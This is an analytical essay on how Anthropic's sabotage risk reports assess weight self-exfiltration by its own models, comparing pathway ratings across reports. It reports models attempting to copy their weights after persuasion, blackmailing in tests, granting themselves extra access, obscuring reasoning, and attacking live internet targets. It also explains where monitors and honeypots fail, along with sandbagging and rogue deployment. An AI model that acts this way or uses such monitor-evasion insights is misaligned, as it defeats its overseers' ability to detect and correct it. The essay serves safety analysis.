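# Weight exfiltration in AI developers' sabotage risk reports, and the controls against it

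## What sabotage risk reports are and why escaped weights matter

In a sabotage risk report, an AI developer estimates how much its own models could contribute to a catastrophe through actions they take without a person directing the harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in October 2025 and has published four more since. The dangers it assesses include weight exfiltration, the unauthorized copying of a model out of its developer's control, and in particular self-exfiltration, in which a model does the copying.

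### What the weights are

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Running the model also takes software, but that software is small and easy to replace, so anyone who has the weights effectively has the model. Anthropic describes its models' weights as multi-terabyte. A terabyte is a trillion bytes, so a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes. That fits on a consumer hard drive, but it is a lot of data to move over a network unnoticed, which helps defenders.

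Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a developer may not learn of the theft for some time, and when it does, it cannot delete the copy from someone else's machine. It also loses most of its other safeguards. While Claude runs on computers that Anthropic controls, Anthropic can filter requests, log conversations, close accounts and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. It can do none of this with a copy running elsewhere, and whoever holds that copy can retrain it to stop refusing requests and pass it on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, treats theft of weights, like misuse of the company's products, as a way people could do catastrophic harm.

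Because escaped weights can't be recalled, a developer also needs a different kind of argument about them. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues separately about threats the company could reverse and threats it could not, and self-exfiltration belongs with the irreversible ones. For most reversible threats, according to the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, Anthropic reasons that a misbehaving model would probably try many times, that monitoring would catch at least one attempt, and that the company could then fix the problem. This argument is much weaker for escaped weights, because a model needs to succeed only once and catching a second attempt does not bring back the first copy.

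### What counts as sabotage

In its October 2025 pilot report, Anthropic (2025) defined sabotage risk as the risk of "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". Misaligned means, roughly, at odds with what the developer intended. The action need not be catastrophic in itself. For example, a model that quietly spoils a piece of safety research causes no immediate harm, but it makes a more dangerous successor more likely to be deployed without proper checks. Anthropic uses the term "pathways" for the intermediate bad outcomes, such as escaped weights, that could lead from an action to a catastrophe. The pilot report lists nine pathways, and self-exfiltration is the sixth.

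Anthropic excluded human misuse from the pilot, meaning every scenario in which a person's intentional harmful act plays the central role. A terrorist who persuades a chatbot to help with a weapon would therefore be covered in other documents or, in the later company-wide reports, in other chapters. Anthropic also excluded lesser faults, such as flattering users and cheating on programming tests. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the announcement that accompanied the pilot, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) justified using a separate term by arguing that, unlike hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods, sabotage poses new risks at high capability and can be hard for a developer to respond to without significant preparation.

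The boundaries of the definition have since changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, included harm that a model does inadvertently, even through "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, excluded honest mistakes but still included the harmful side effects of misaligned actions. It also described the outcomes as "significantly harmful" rather than "catastrophic", the earlier wording.

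The difference in wording affects which leaks count as sabotage. Suppose a model misreads a configuration file and sends a backup of the weights to a server outside the company. That could count as sabotage under the February wording, but under the April wording it is an honest mistake and out of scope. The weights have left the company either way, so anyone writing about exfiltration does better to cover such mistakes too. thezvi makes a similar objection to the August report, in which Anthropic again excludes honest mistakes, and points to recent failures at OpenAI in which most of the harm was incidental.

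### Who might take them

An outsider has to break into the developer's systems, while an employee may already have access or can ask for it. A model already runs inside those systems and uses the permissions its developer gave it for its work, such as permission to run code, start computing jobs and read from storage.

Those permissions can be broad. Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of the April update, worked extensively inside Anthropic as an autonomous agent (a model that carries out tasks with little step-by-step direction). It could use the company's computing resources but had no permission to manage access controls. Anthropic concluded that the limits on the model's access were not enough on their own to rule out any of the pathways it considered. A model with this kind of access is more like an employee than an outside intruder, and one of Anthropic's security goals uses "insiders"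 to mean both humans and AI systems.

Unlike a human thief, a model cannot carry a drive out of the building, so a copy of its weights has to leave over a network or with a person's help. But a developer may run thousands of instances of a model at once, at all hours. These instances are identical, as a company's employees never are, so the same thing would tempt them all. Defenders judge a human thief by skill, money and motive, whereas for a model they ask whether it could carry out the copying and whether it has any propensity to try. A developer can test both, at least imperfectly, before giving the model access.

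Some cases have features of both theft and self-exfiltration. If an employee orders a model to copy the weights out, the case is theft because the human's intention is central, but the data leaves by the same route as in self-exfiltration. The layout of the February company-wide report reflects this overlap. Anthropic lists controls against weight theft among its protections against chemical and biological weapons, puts self-exfiltration among the sabotage pathways, and describes its weight security in an appendix, so the sabotage chapter contains only part of the argument.

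### The reports so far

Anthropic wrote the pilot report as practice. Its policy at the time required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model passed a set threshold for automating AI research, and no model had yet passed it. Bowman and colleagues called the document a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because they were describing the risk as they found it, without claiming to have reached any particular level of safety.

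Anthropic says on its policy page that by the time of Claude Opus 4.5, it had become harder to rule out the research threshold with confidence, and the judgment had become more subjective than the company liked. It therefore promised to write a sabotage report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The next report, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, fulfilled that promise. Two weeks later, a rewritten policy took effect and introduced periodic reports on the company as a whole.

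| Published | Report | Models in focus | Verdict on sabotage or misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | Anthropic, pilot | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 10, 2026 | Anthropic, sabotage report | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, first company-wide report | Chiefly Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
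| April 7, 2026 | Anthropic, update on one model | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 14, 2026 | Anthropic, second company-wide report | Claude Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2 | Low |

The conclusion hardly changed between October and February, but the argument for it did. In the pilot, Anthropic relied on Opus 4's limitations: the model often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of autonomous work, and it could not reliably hide what it was doing. By February, Anthropic was describing a model that was highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. In April, it wrote "hours or days". As Anthropic becomes less able to cite the models' incompetence, its argument depends more on the claim that they have no dangerous goals and on the monitoring and security around them.

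In its April update, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, and also reported errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks with this model, but thought the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable ones.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that Anthropic published the new report on August 14, covering the period to July 15, and raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" is the current name for the chapter that used to be about sabotage. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.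 thezvi reads the formal argument as still supporting "very low", with Anthropic choosing "low" because it had become less certain. The two accounts are compatible, since such incidents are a good reason for Anthropic to trust its own argument less.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during hacking tests. The test instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching roughly 141,000 past transcripts and disclosed them on July 30. The fourth, from January 2026, turned up later because the first search had missed some transcripts. The targets were third parties' systems, not Anthropic's weights,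 but the unnoticed internet connection is still a concern because Anthropic's defense against exfiltration depends partly on knowing where data can go.

The ratings are verbal, so a reader can tell that the change from "very low" to "low" is an increase, but not how large it is. In the pilot, Anthropic declined to put a number on the risk because it did not think it understood the pathways well enough for its staff to agree on one. The rating also covers all pathways together, not escaped weights specifically.

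The August report appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. The policy calls for one every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on December 2, still lists version 3.4, in effect since July, as the newest. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish item based on the headline and opening lines of a Financial Times article, reports that Anthropic has activated part of the policy. The evidence is thin, but activation could matter because some of the policy's duties start only when a model crosses a threshold.

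### What the policy asks for

Under version 3.4, each Risk Report must cover every publicly deployed model and any internal model that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. The cut-off date for coverage can be at most 30 days before publication. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model is significantly riskier, it must publish an analysis of that model within 30 days. Each report must specify the threats, give evidence of the models' capabilities and behavior, describe the protections and their effectiveness, and state how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it.

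The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on other developers' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report. Anthropic may redact the public version, for instance where details would help an attacker, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. Outside review is required when a significantly redacted report covers models past the automated-research threshold. It is also required when the trust requests it, and that review may be public or private. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of the reports.

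When Anthropic describes a protection in a Risk Report, it commits either to keep its practice in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy departures. This matters for weight security because the commitment covers any limit on outbound data that a report describes.

The policy sets no firm ceiling on risk. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation itself but says it cannot guarantee it. It does promise to describe its models, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. A reader can check whether a report discloses these things, but whether the risk is acceptable remains a matter of judgment.

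### Whether other developers do the same

Other frontier developers apparently haven't published reports in this form. In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues knew of no complete affirmative case from any of them. When the rewritten policy came out in February 2026, the research organization GovAI wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it hoped other companies would adopt Risk Reports too, but noted that such reports still rely largely on what a company chooses to say about itself.

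The nearest comparable document is METR's pilot assessment, published in May 2026, of misalignment risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarizes it. All four companies took part and gave METR access to models, so the assessment is broader than anything Anthropic has written about itself. But a third party's assessment is no substitute for a developer's own commitment to describe its protections and stand by that description.

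Legislation may narrow the gap. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues discuss California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the legal frameworks that bear on models a company uses internally. They note that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. A model with access to its developer's systems could try to copy its weights during those weeks, so a report published only at the public launch comes too late for this risk.

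## Placing weight exfiltration among the sabotage routes

In each sabotage risk report, a developer has to decide how much attention to give weight exfiltration relative to other sabotage routes. Anthropic's reasoning is easiest to follow in its pilot report, where it applied the same steps to nine pathways and presented the results side by side.

### The method

Anthropic begins by naming a pathway and describing how it could lead to catastrophe. For self-exfiltration, it describes a model that copies weights (its own or another model's) to an outside server, sets up the software to run them there, and pays for or steals more computing power. The description ends with the model able to operate without monitoring, and doesn't continue to a catastrophe. Anthropic expects the overwhelming majority of the risk to come through one of the nine outcomes, or through something similar enough that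 the same safeguards address it.

The next step is to estimate the frequency and complexity of the misaligned actions the pathway would require. Frequency is how often the model would have to misbehave to reach the outcome. Complexity is the difficulty of the hardest single action, so a plan with fifty easy steps and one very hard one counts as very hard.

Anthropic then lists the mitigating factors and rates each one strong, moderate or weak. The factors cover limits on what the model can do, evidence about its goals, the company's ability to detect and respond to bad behavior, and circumstances specific to the pathway.

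A rating measures how much the factor adds to Anthropic's confidence that this pathway is not a major risk, rather than the quality of the safeguard itself. For example, automated review of how staff use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is part of a weak factor against a model that quietly underperforms and part of a moderate factor against one that tampers with a particular experiment. The ratings don't add up to a score, and the method doesn't specify how many moderate factors equal one strong one.

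The ratings depend on Opus 4's limitations more than is obvious. Anthropic listed weak capabilities as a factor only where they would directly stop the model. In other cases, weak capabilities still made the company confident that a simple monitor would catch a clumsy model. A monitoring rating can therefore fall for a more capable model, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

The table gives the pilot's estimates, along with its ratings for lack of propensity and for monitoring. "Strong" is a favorable rating in both of the last two columns. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability.

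| Pathway in the pilot | Frequency | Complexity | Lack of propensity | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | High | Low | Strong | Weak |
| 2. Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| 3. Code backdoors to help future misaligned models | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| 4. Poisoning the training data of future models | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
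| 5. Leaks that sabotage the developer | Low | Low | Moderate | Weak |
| 6. Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation | Low | High | Moderate | Strong |
| 7. Persistent rogue internal deployment | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak |
| 8. Research sabotage within other major AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| 9. Decision sabotage within major governments | High | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |

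Seven of the nine sabotage routes involve models used inside Anthropic. The company expects its models to get many of their most powerful permissions there first, and large amounts of computing power are most accessible there. It also thinks goals such as self-preservation are most likely to become relevant there.

### Why frequency and complexity matter

If a model has to take many misaligned actions, its developer has many chances to catch it. Anthropic thinks a handful of unambiguous detections could lead the company to stop using the model for important work, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely, so the model has to escape notice nearly every time.

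Even a poor monitor is very likely to detect a long campaign of harmful actions, though it is nearly useless against a single one. If a monitor catches only 5 percent of harmful actions, a single action has a 95 percent chance of going unnoticed. The chance that a hundred of them all go unnoticed is 0.95 to the hundredth power, or about 0.6 percent.

This assumes that the monitor has an independent chance of catching each action, which may not be true. Anthropic worried that some sandbagging is so straightforward that a model would never reason about it in writing, and Anthropic's monitors depend heavily on written reasoning. A monitor that misses one such action for that reason will probably miss the next hundred too.

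Frequency also affects how much a developer can conclude from testing a model's goals. An odd prompt might push an otherwise well-behaved model into one bad action, but a model would need a fairly consistent goal to behave badly across many unrelated conversations, and testing should reveal such a goal. The table fits this reasoning. All three pathways rated strong for lack of propensity need high or moderate frequency, and every low-frequency pathway, including self-exfiltration, is rated only moderate.

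Complex actions are easier to defend against because they tend to fail, and the failures leave traces. Anthropic expected that if Opus 4 had tried something difficult, the company would have seen failed attempts and then added safeguards against that route.

How reassuring this is depends on the model. In the pilot, Anthropic judged that keeping an escaped copy running would take sustained work "near or beyond the limits" of Opus 4's capabilities. In April, it used almost the same sentence about Mythos Preview, which it described as significantly more capable than any model before it. Both statements can be true if the work is hard enough. But a model may still manage work that is only "near" its limits, so a developer that reuses the wording for a new model should explain what it has tested since the last one.

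These general arguments help little when a pathway doesn't require many actions or difficult ones, so the developer has to point to specific safeguards. In the pilot, leaks are such a pathway.

### Self-exfiltration and its neighbors

The label "low frequency, high complexity" covers two different stages of self-exfiltration. Copying the weights out would take fairly few actions, all highly suspicious, along with planning and knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Running the escaped copy would then take continuous effort. Anthropic called the pathway low-frequency because it can intervene most easily during the first stage.

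That seems right, but the complexity rating still depends partly on the later stage. In April, Anthropic added that bad actors could obtain escaped weights even if the model's attempt to operate on its own failed. In that case, the risk depends on how hard it is to get the weights out, however difficult it would be to run a business from a rented server. A report would be clearer if it rated the two stages separately.

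Targeted sabotage of research has the same label as self-exfiltration, but its rating for monitoring was only moderate, while self-exfiltration's was strong. This is probably because a tampered experiment can look like an ordinary bug, whereas a transfer of weights to an unknown server has few innocent explanations.

Leaking information is much easier. A model that does office work can already read internal messages, strategy documents and code, and it needs only one chance to post them publicly. In the pilot, Anthropic rated every factor mitigating this risk as weak except lack of propensity. It took some precautions, such as asking users to approve unfamiliar commands, but did not apply them consistently. Most technical employees, and so the agents they run, could gather a lot of sensitive material without being blocked. The exception was customer data, which had strict limits on access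 and retention.

In a small test of propensity, Anthropic set up Opus 4 much like a coding assistant and had it come across documents that seemed to expose severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI developer. Opus 4 sent no data out in any of 11 scenarios, each run ten times. This is encouraging, but 110 runs without a leak can't rule out a leak rate of one in a hundred, and Anthropic thought that even a handful of leaks could have an outsized effect.

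Leaks would also do a different kind of harm, by reducing Anthropic's competitive advantage. That adds to catastrophic risk only if the company's success makes AI safer on balance, an assumption Anthropic states openly. A reader who rejects this assumption need not count leaks, or at least this version of them, as a catastrophic risk, but the case for worrying about escaped weights does not depend on it.

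Diffuse sandbagging is very different from self-exfiltration. A model doing safety research could write buggy code, pursue unpromising ideas or report false conclusions slightly more often than its real ability would explain. Each lapse looks like an ordinary mistake, so monitoring finds little. Anthropic was reassured because the model would have to do this constantly and people still reviewed the work. It thought selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than triple the time a given experiment took. By April, it had raised that estimate to quadruple, for projects that are the main priority of at least one staff member.

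In the same update, Anthropic argued that sandbagging becomes easier to notice as it becomes more harmful. It said that rare, mild sandbagging might escape notice but would do little damage, and that severe sandbagging would be obvious to researchers who care about their results. This is not true of self-exfiltration, because a successful copy is no easier to notice when the model is more dangerous.

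Rogue internal deployment is the sabotage route most similar to self-exfiltration. In both cases a model ends up running unsupervised, and the main difference is whose computers it runs on. According to the pilot, the rogue copy could be a complete instance with its own chips, or just a program with privileged access to a model that is already running. Anthropic counts a deployment under this pathway only if it persists, and treats one that lasts less than a few days as targeted sabotage.

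The two routes need different defenses. In a rogue deployment the weights never leave, so limiting outbound data does not prevent one. But the rogue copy has to keep using Anthropic's scarce chips, and many employees might ask who is using them. An escaped copy has to find hardware elsewhere. In the pilot, Anthropic expected to detect such a copy partly because outside computing providers might become suspicious. That would happen only after the weights had left, though it might cut short the escaped model's activities.

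One pathway can also lead to another, which the table doesn't show. In April, Anthropic thought it somewhat likely that automated review would catch a rogue deployment, or an attempt at one, before the model used it for something worse. The main exception was harm that happens quickly, and the company's first example was weight exfiltration. A code backdoor could also lead to exfiltration, by making it easier for a later model to break into the systems that hold the weights. An estimate of exfiltration risk that covers only direct attempts to copy weights will therefore be too low.

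### Whether Anthropic ranked the routes

Anthropic did not give an overall ranking. It wrote in the pilot's conclusion that "we do not have a confident ranking among pathways" in terms of expected harm, which accounts for both likelihood and severity. In the pilot's opening summary, it likewise described several threats with similar but low levels of risk.

The company did make some narrower comparisons. It judged leaks to be the least well mitigated pathway and the most likely to lead to a significant incident with Opus 4, but it expected a leak to contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct pathways would.

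In the pilot, Anthropic also thought that a successful self-exfiltration had relatively low potential for catastrophic harm compared with most other pathways. It rated five mitigating factors for self-exfiltration as moderate or better, more than for any other pathway. It did not say where self-exfiltration ranked on likelihood. Anthropic thought that use in governments accounted for a large majority of the risk outside its own internal use.

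These comparisons cannot show which pathway is worst overall. Suppose a serious leak is ten times as likely as an escape of weights. The escape is still the bigger risk if it would do more than ten times as much harm. Anthropic published no such numbers, so the pilot does not show that leaks are the top sabotage risk or that self-exfiltration is a minor one.

The August report has a formula that makes the missing numbers easier to see. As thezvi describes it, Anthropic treats risk as the product of three terms:

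risk = probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of that harm left unmitigated

thezvi calls this an accounting identity, true by definition but useful only to someone who can measure the terms. Anthropic applies it to different kinds of misalignment, not to one pathway at a time. Still, the terms correspond to likelihood, severity and mitigation, and a developer that wanted to rank its pathways would need at least rough values for all of them.

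By April, the order on mitigation had changed. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic cut its monitoring rating for self-exfiltration from strong to weak, while targeted sabotage and code backdoors kept their moderate ratings. Persistent rogue internal deployment now had perhaps the weakest defenses on the list. Anthropic rated lack of propensity for it as weak, because a model might plausibly launch one just to get around a permission or a rate limit. It also rated both kinds of monitoring as weak. The only moderate factor was the absence of evidence that the model would use such a deployment for harm. The pilot's table suggests that self-exfiltration is the route monitoring handles best, but that is no longer true for Mythos Preview.

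### How the list changed

By February 2026, Anthropic had dropped leaks from the list. It analyzed the same eight pathways in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and in the first company-wide report later that month. A plausible reason for dropping leaks is that Anthropic had already described them in the pilot as the pathway furthest from direct catastrophic harm.

Leaving leaks off a list of catastrophic risks makes sense, but leaks still matter to people who guard weights. Self-exfiltration requires knowledge of the developer's systems, and leaked code or internal documents could give that knowledge to an outside attacker. A developer that follows the shorter list should still consider leaks elsewhere, at least as a step toward weight theft.

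The April update covers six pathways. Anthropic left out the two that involve other AI developers and governments because it had released Mythos Preview only to a small set of customers, which reduced the risk from outside use enough that the company did not consider that risk. Anthropic's later alignment update for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a Pathway 7, and the August report, according to thezvi, covers eight again.

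In April, Anthropic also changed how it organized the argument. A model causes harm through a pathway only if it attempts the harmful action and succeeds, so Anthropic first assessed how likely Mythos Preview was to make such an attempt, then how likely the safeguards were to fail, and then applied both conclusions to each pathway. It dropped the column for frequency and complexity from the summary table but still discussed them in the text. The new structure avoids repeating the same evidence for every pathway, but a general conclusion about monitoring may fit most pathways and still be wrong for self-exfiltration, where one success is enough.

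Self-exfiltration is Pathway 6 in the pilot but Pathway 5 in the later lists, where Pathway 6 is rogue internal deployment. Matching pathways by name is therefore safer when comparing reports.

Anthropic does not claim that any version of the list is complete. In both the pilot and the April update, it said that it did not think anyone deeply understood the full range of such risks. It claimed only that its safeguards against the listed pathways would also cover most of what it had left out. In August, Anthropic made a version of this a numbered claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", which thezvi disputes.

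### Threats that cannot be undone

Frequency and complexity help to predict whether a developer will catch a model attempting sabotage, but not whether catching it would still limit the harm. In the pilot, Anthropic argued that it could reverse most of the harm from targeted sabotage of research if it found out reasonably quickly, so catching even a low percentage of attempts would probably be enough. That argument does not apply to weights that have already been copied to someone else's server.

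In April, Anthropic acknowledged that asynchronous monitoring, meaning review after the fact, is unsuitable for pathways that involve unrecoverable actions. For those pathways, it has to rely on measures that block an action before it takes effect, and it said the effectiveness of these measures varied by pathway.

In the August report, Anthropic divides its case that harm is likely to be mitigated into four claims, which cover reversible threats from internal use, diffuse sandbagging, irreversible threats from internal use, and outside use. Diffuse sandbagging presumably gets its own claim because the usual argument, that a monitor will catch at least one attempt, is weak when each attempt looks like a mistake. According to thezvi, Anthropic narrows the discussion of irreversible threats to self-exfiltration and persistent rogue internal deployment.

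Rogue deployment and weight exfiltration are irreversible in different ways. Anthropic can shut down a rogue deployment once it finds one, because it owns the machines, but it may be unable to undo what the model did in the meantime. In April the company pointed out that a rogue deployment that runs for months has to get past future safeguards as well as current ones. An escaped copy faces only the safeguards of whoever holds it, which may be weaker than Anthropic's or nonexistent.

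Whether a threat is reversible can also depend on timing. Engineers can remove a code backdoor when they find it, but that doesn't undo the theft if someone has already used it to take the weights. Leaks, which are no longer on the list, would also count as irreversible, since nobody can recall a document from the open internet. Leaks show that irreversibility and severity are separate questions, and a report should assess both.

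Monitoring can only reduce the risk of self-exfiltration so far, because a successful attempt can't be undone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt to copy the weights has a 5 percent chance of succeeding and a 60 percent chance of failing and being noticed by staff, who then close the gap for good. In the other 35 percent of cases, the attempt fails unnoticed and the model tries again. The model eventually succeeds in 5 cases out of 65, or about 8 percent of the time. If staff noticed every failure, the risk would fall only to 5 percent, because the first attempt might succeed. To reduce it further, the developer has to make each attempt less likely to work or make the model less likely to try.

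## Rating the likelihood of self-exfiltration and the harm it would do

To do serious harm by copying itself, a model would have to have a motive for escaping, get its weights out, find and pay for computers, and avoid detection for long enough to do damage. Anthropic's reports describe roughly this sequence, and most of the mitigating factors make one or two of the steps harder. Not every route to harm goes through all the steps, so one strong barrier may not be enough to keep the risk low. Other people can misuse escaped weights even if the model never manages to run itself, so some barriers matter less than they seem to.

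### The ratings

The table matches each factor to the step it mainly addresses. Anthropic's two February 2026 reports, one on Claude Opus 4.6 and one on the whole company, share a column because they give this pathway the same ratings in nearly the same words.

| Step | Mitigating factor | Pilot, October 2025 (Opus 4) | February 2026 (Opus 4.6) | April 2026 (Mythos Preview) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
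| Wanting to leave | Lack of propensity | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Getting the weights out | Security on the weights | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Finding and paying for computers | Limits on self-funded operation | Moderate | Weak | No separate rating |
| Staying undetected | Monitoring and odds of detection | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Doing serious harm | Limited stakes | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

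The three factors that concern a model's ability to exfiltrate itself without being caught all fell or disappeared. The other two are that the model probably isn't inclined to exfiltrate itself and that it probably wouldn't do much harm if it did. Both stayed at moderate, and by April they were the only moderate factors left. This is awkward for a developer, because better security improves neither.

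Anthropic did not explain any of these changes in its discussions of the pathway, but the wording around the ratings also changed, often in ways that suggest a reason.

In August, Anthropic used a series of numbered claims to argue that it would probably catch a self-exfiltration and probably limit the harm, according to thezvi. To show that it would catch one, it relied on its claim that its threat modeling is sufficient, which thezvi considers a poor argument. A company can list threats well and still fail to catch them. thezvi was also unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future attempts.

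The same report raised the overall misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents rather than an escape attempt. Anthropic cited those incidents again in its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The difference between the two ratings is small. The June system card for Mythos 5 gave the risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in the body until Anthropic corrected the summary.

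### Whether a model would try to leave

For the pilot, Anthropic had an automated agent test Opus 4 in many simulated situations. Opus 4 tried to copy its weights out only in unusual conversations, after the agent had led it to believe over many turns that leaving was the ethical choice. It never tried on its own initiative, even in honeypots (fake opportunities) where escape looked very likely to succeed.

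Anthropic still rated this evidence only moderate. Opus 4 had some preference for preserving itself, and the company could not rule out that the model would act on it after learning that it was about to be taken out of service. Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in other tests. Anthropic could not get variants of those tests to produce escape attempts, but it found the blackmail concerning.

In April, Anthropic traced blackmail by Claude models to behavior learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, that later training does not fully suppress. If this is right, the blackmail is more a sign of a habit that certain situations can trigger than of a secret plan. That is somewhat reassuring for sabotage that takes months of consistent effort, but less so for self-exfiltration, where one lapse might be enough.

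Opus 4 behaved very differently when Anthropic tested it as a copy supposedly running on an outside server. With a modified system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), it was very likely to carry on with whatever goals the prompt set. It did not appear to treat unauthorized operation as a problem, and Anthropic thought it unlikely to delete itself or report the escape.

The instance that arranges an escape need not be typical of the model. A single instance that became misaligned during an odd conversation could copy the weights and write instructions for the copy, and an otherwise ordinary Opus 4 would probably follow them. The model's reluctance to leave would not help once the copy had escaped, and it would not prevent theft by a human. Anthropic answered that an escaped Opus 4 was very unlikely to pursue goals leading directly to catastrophe, and that a prompt from a misaligned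 author would raise the likelihood only slightly.

By February, Anthropic expected that any serious incident with Opus 4.6 would need very unusual triggers, plus jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's training) or something similar to make the outside copy cooperate. Opus 4 had apparently needed only a system prompt. Opus 4.6 may be better in this respect, but Anthropic cited its general alignment assessment when discussing the pathway and did not mention repeating the earlier test. The two halves of the pilot's evidence conflicted, so a developer that makes this claim should run the test on each new model and publish the result.

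In April, the concern changed again, because Mythos Preview's main known fault was insufficient respect for boundaries. The model was sometimes willing to take misaligned actions to finish a difficult task, and in training it sometimes gave itself more access when blocked. Anthropic therefore thought that if the model attempted self-exfiltration, it would most likely do so as an egregious workaround, perhaps during a long task for which an outside copy would be useful. Anthropic considered such an extreme violation unlikely, and it did not expect a reckless model to hide what it was doing.

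I would put less weight on the last point than on the others.

Earlier versions of Mythos Preview actively obscured what they were doing in rare cases. Even a model that doesn't try to hide can finish exfiltrating its weights before anyone looks.

The April explanation also affects which tests are useful. A honeypot that offers a model a chance to escape tests whether escape is one of its goals. A model that copies its weights only to finish a task might ignore that chance. To test for this kind of attempt, a developer needs difficult tasks in which moving the weights would be a convenient shortcut.

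Some evidence from the summer fits the April picture. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one challenge 122 times in late July with several models. It had removed the normal safeguards and deliberately given the models internet access. In ten runs, models acted against real targets on the live internet, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. These results are little evidence of whether Mythos 5 would want to leave Anthropic, but they do suggest that it crosses boundaries in pursuit of a goal. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its report.

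Past good behavior may also be a poor guide to more capable models. thezvi expects a misaligned model to attempt a strategy only if it thinks the strategy might work and is worth the risk, or if it is not smart enough to see that it won't. Such a model could gain the ability to escape well before it first tried. Honeypots are meant to reveal whether a model would try to escape, but they work only if the model believes they are real. In the pilot, Anthropic already saw signs that two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, were aware of being tested.

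Even a low propensity to self-exfiltrate may be too high, because developers use their models for so many tasks. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of trying on each task, the chance of at least one attempt over a million tasks is about 63 percent. A test of a few thousand runs would probably not include a single attempt.

### Getting the weights out unnoticed

The pilot's strong rating for detection depended heavily on Anthropic's expectation that Opus 4 would reveal any plan in its written reasoning and would fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. Anthropic had some direct evidence from SHADE-Arena, an evaluation that gives a model a harmless main task and a harmful side task to complete in secret. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing first, it could not avoid mentioning the side task.

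Anthropic gave two further reasons. It thought an attempt would plausibly happen in a tool like Claude Code, where a live user could see the reasoning and step in. It also counted on outside computing providers, and anyone who funded the copy, to be suspicious.

The February discussion no longer included either reason and covered only monitoring of internal use. By then Opus 4.6 was working in some settings without a human operator, so Anthropic could rely less on a live user, which may explain the drop to moderate. The removal of the point about outside providers is harder to explain, since those providers had presumably not become less suspicious. Without that point, no rated factor covers detection after the weights have left.

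The summary table in the Opus 4.6 report also lists "high odds of detection" next to the monitoring rating, as if it were a separate factor. The report's text has no factor by that name, so a reader who counts both is probably counting the same evidence twice.

In April, the rating fell to weak. In February, Anthropic had found it "very likely" that a model would need to make its attempt obvious in its reasoning. In April, it found this only "likely" and said that the model "would not necessarily succeed on its first attempt", a much weaker statement than its earlier one about visible failures. Anthropic had become less sure that there would be a failed attempt to catch, although its confidence that monitoring would catch one rose from "more likely than not" to "likely". It also found that Mythos Preview was more reliable than earlier models at keeping a hidden purpose out of its written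 reasoning.

Anthropic added in April that a quick response could still reduce the impact of a successful first attempt. This is plausible if, for example, a provider shuts down the outside server before anyone copies the weights again, though Anthropic would first have to find the server.

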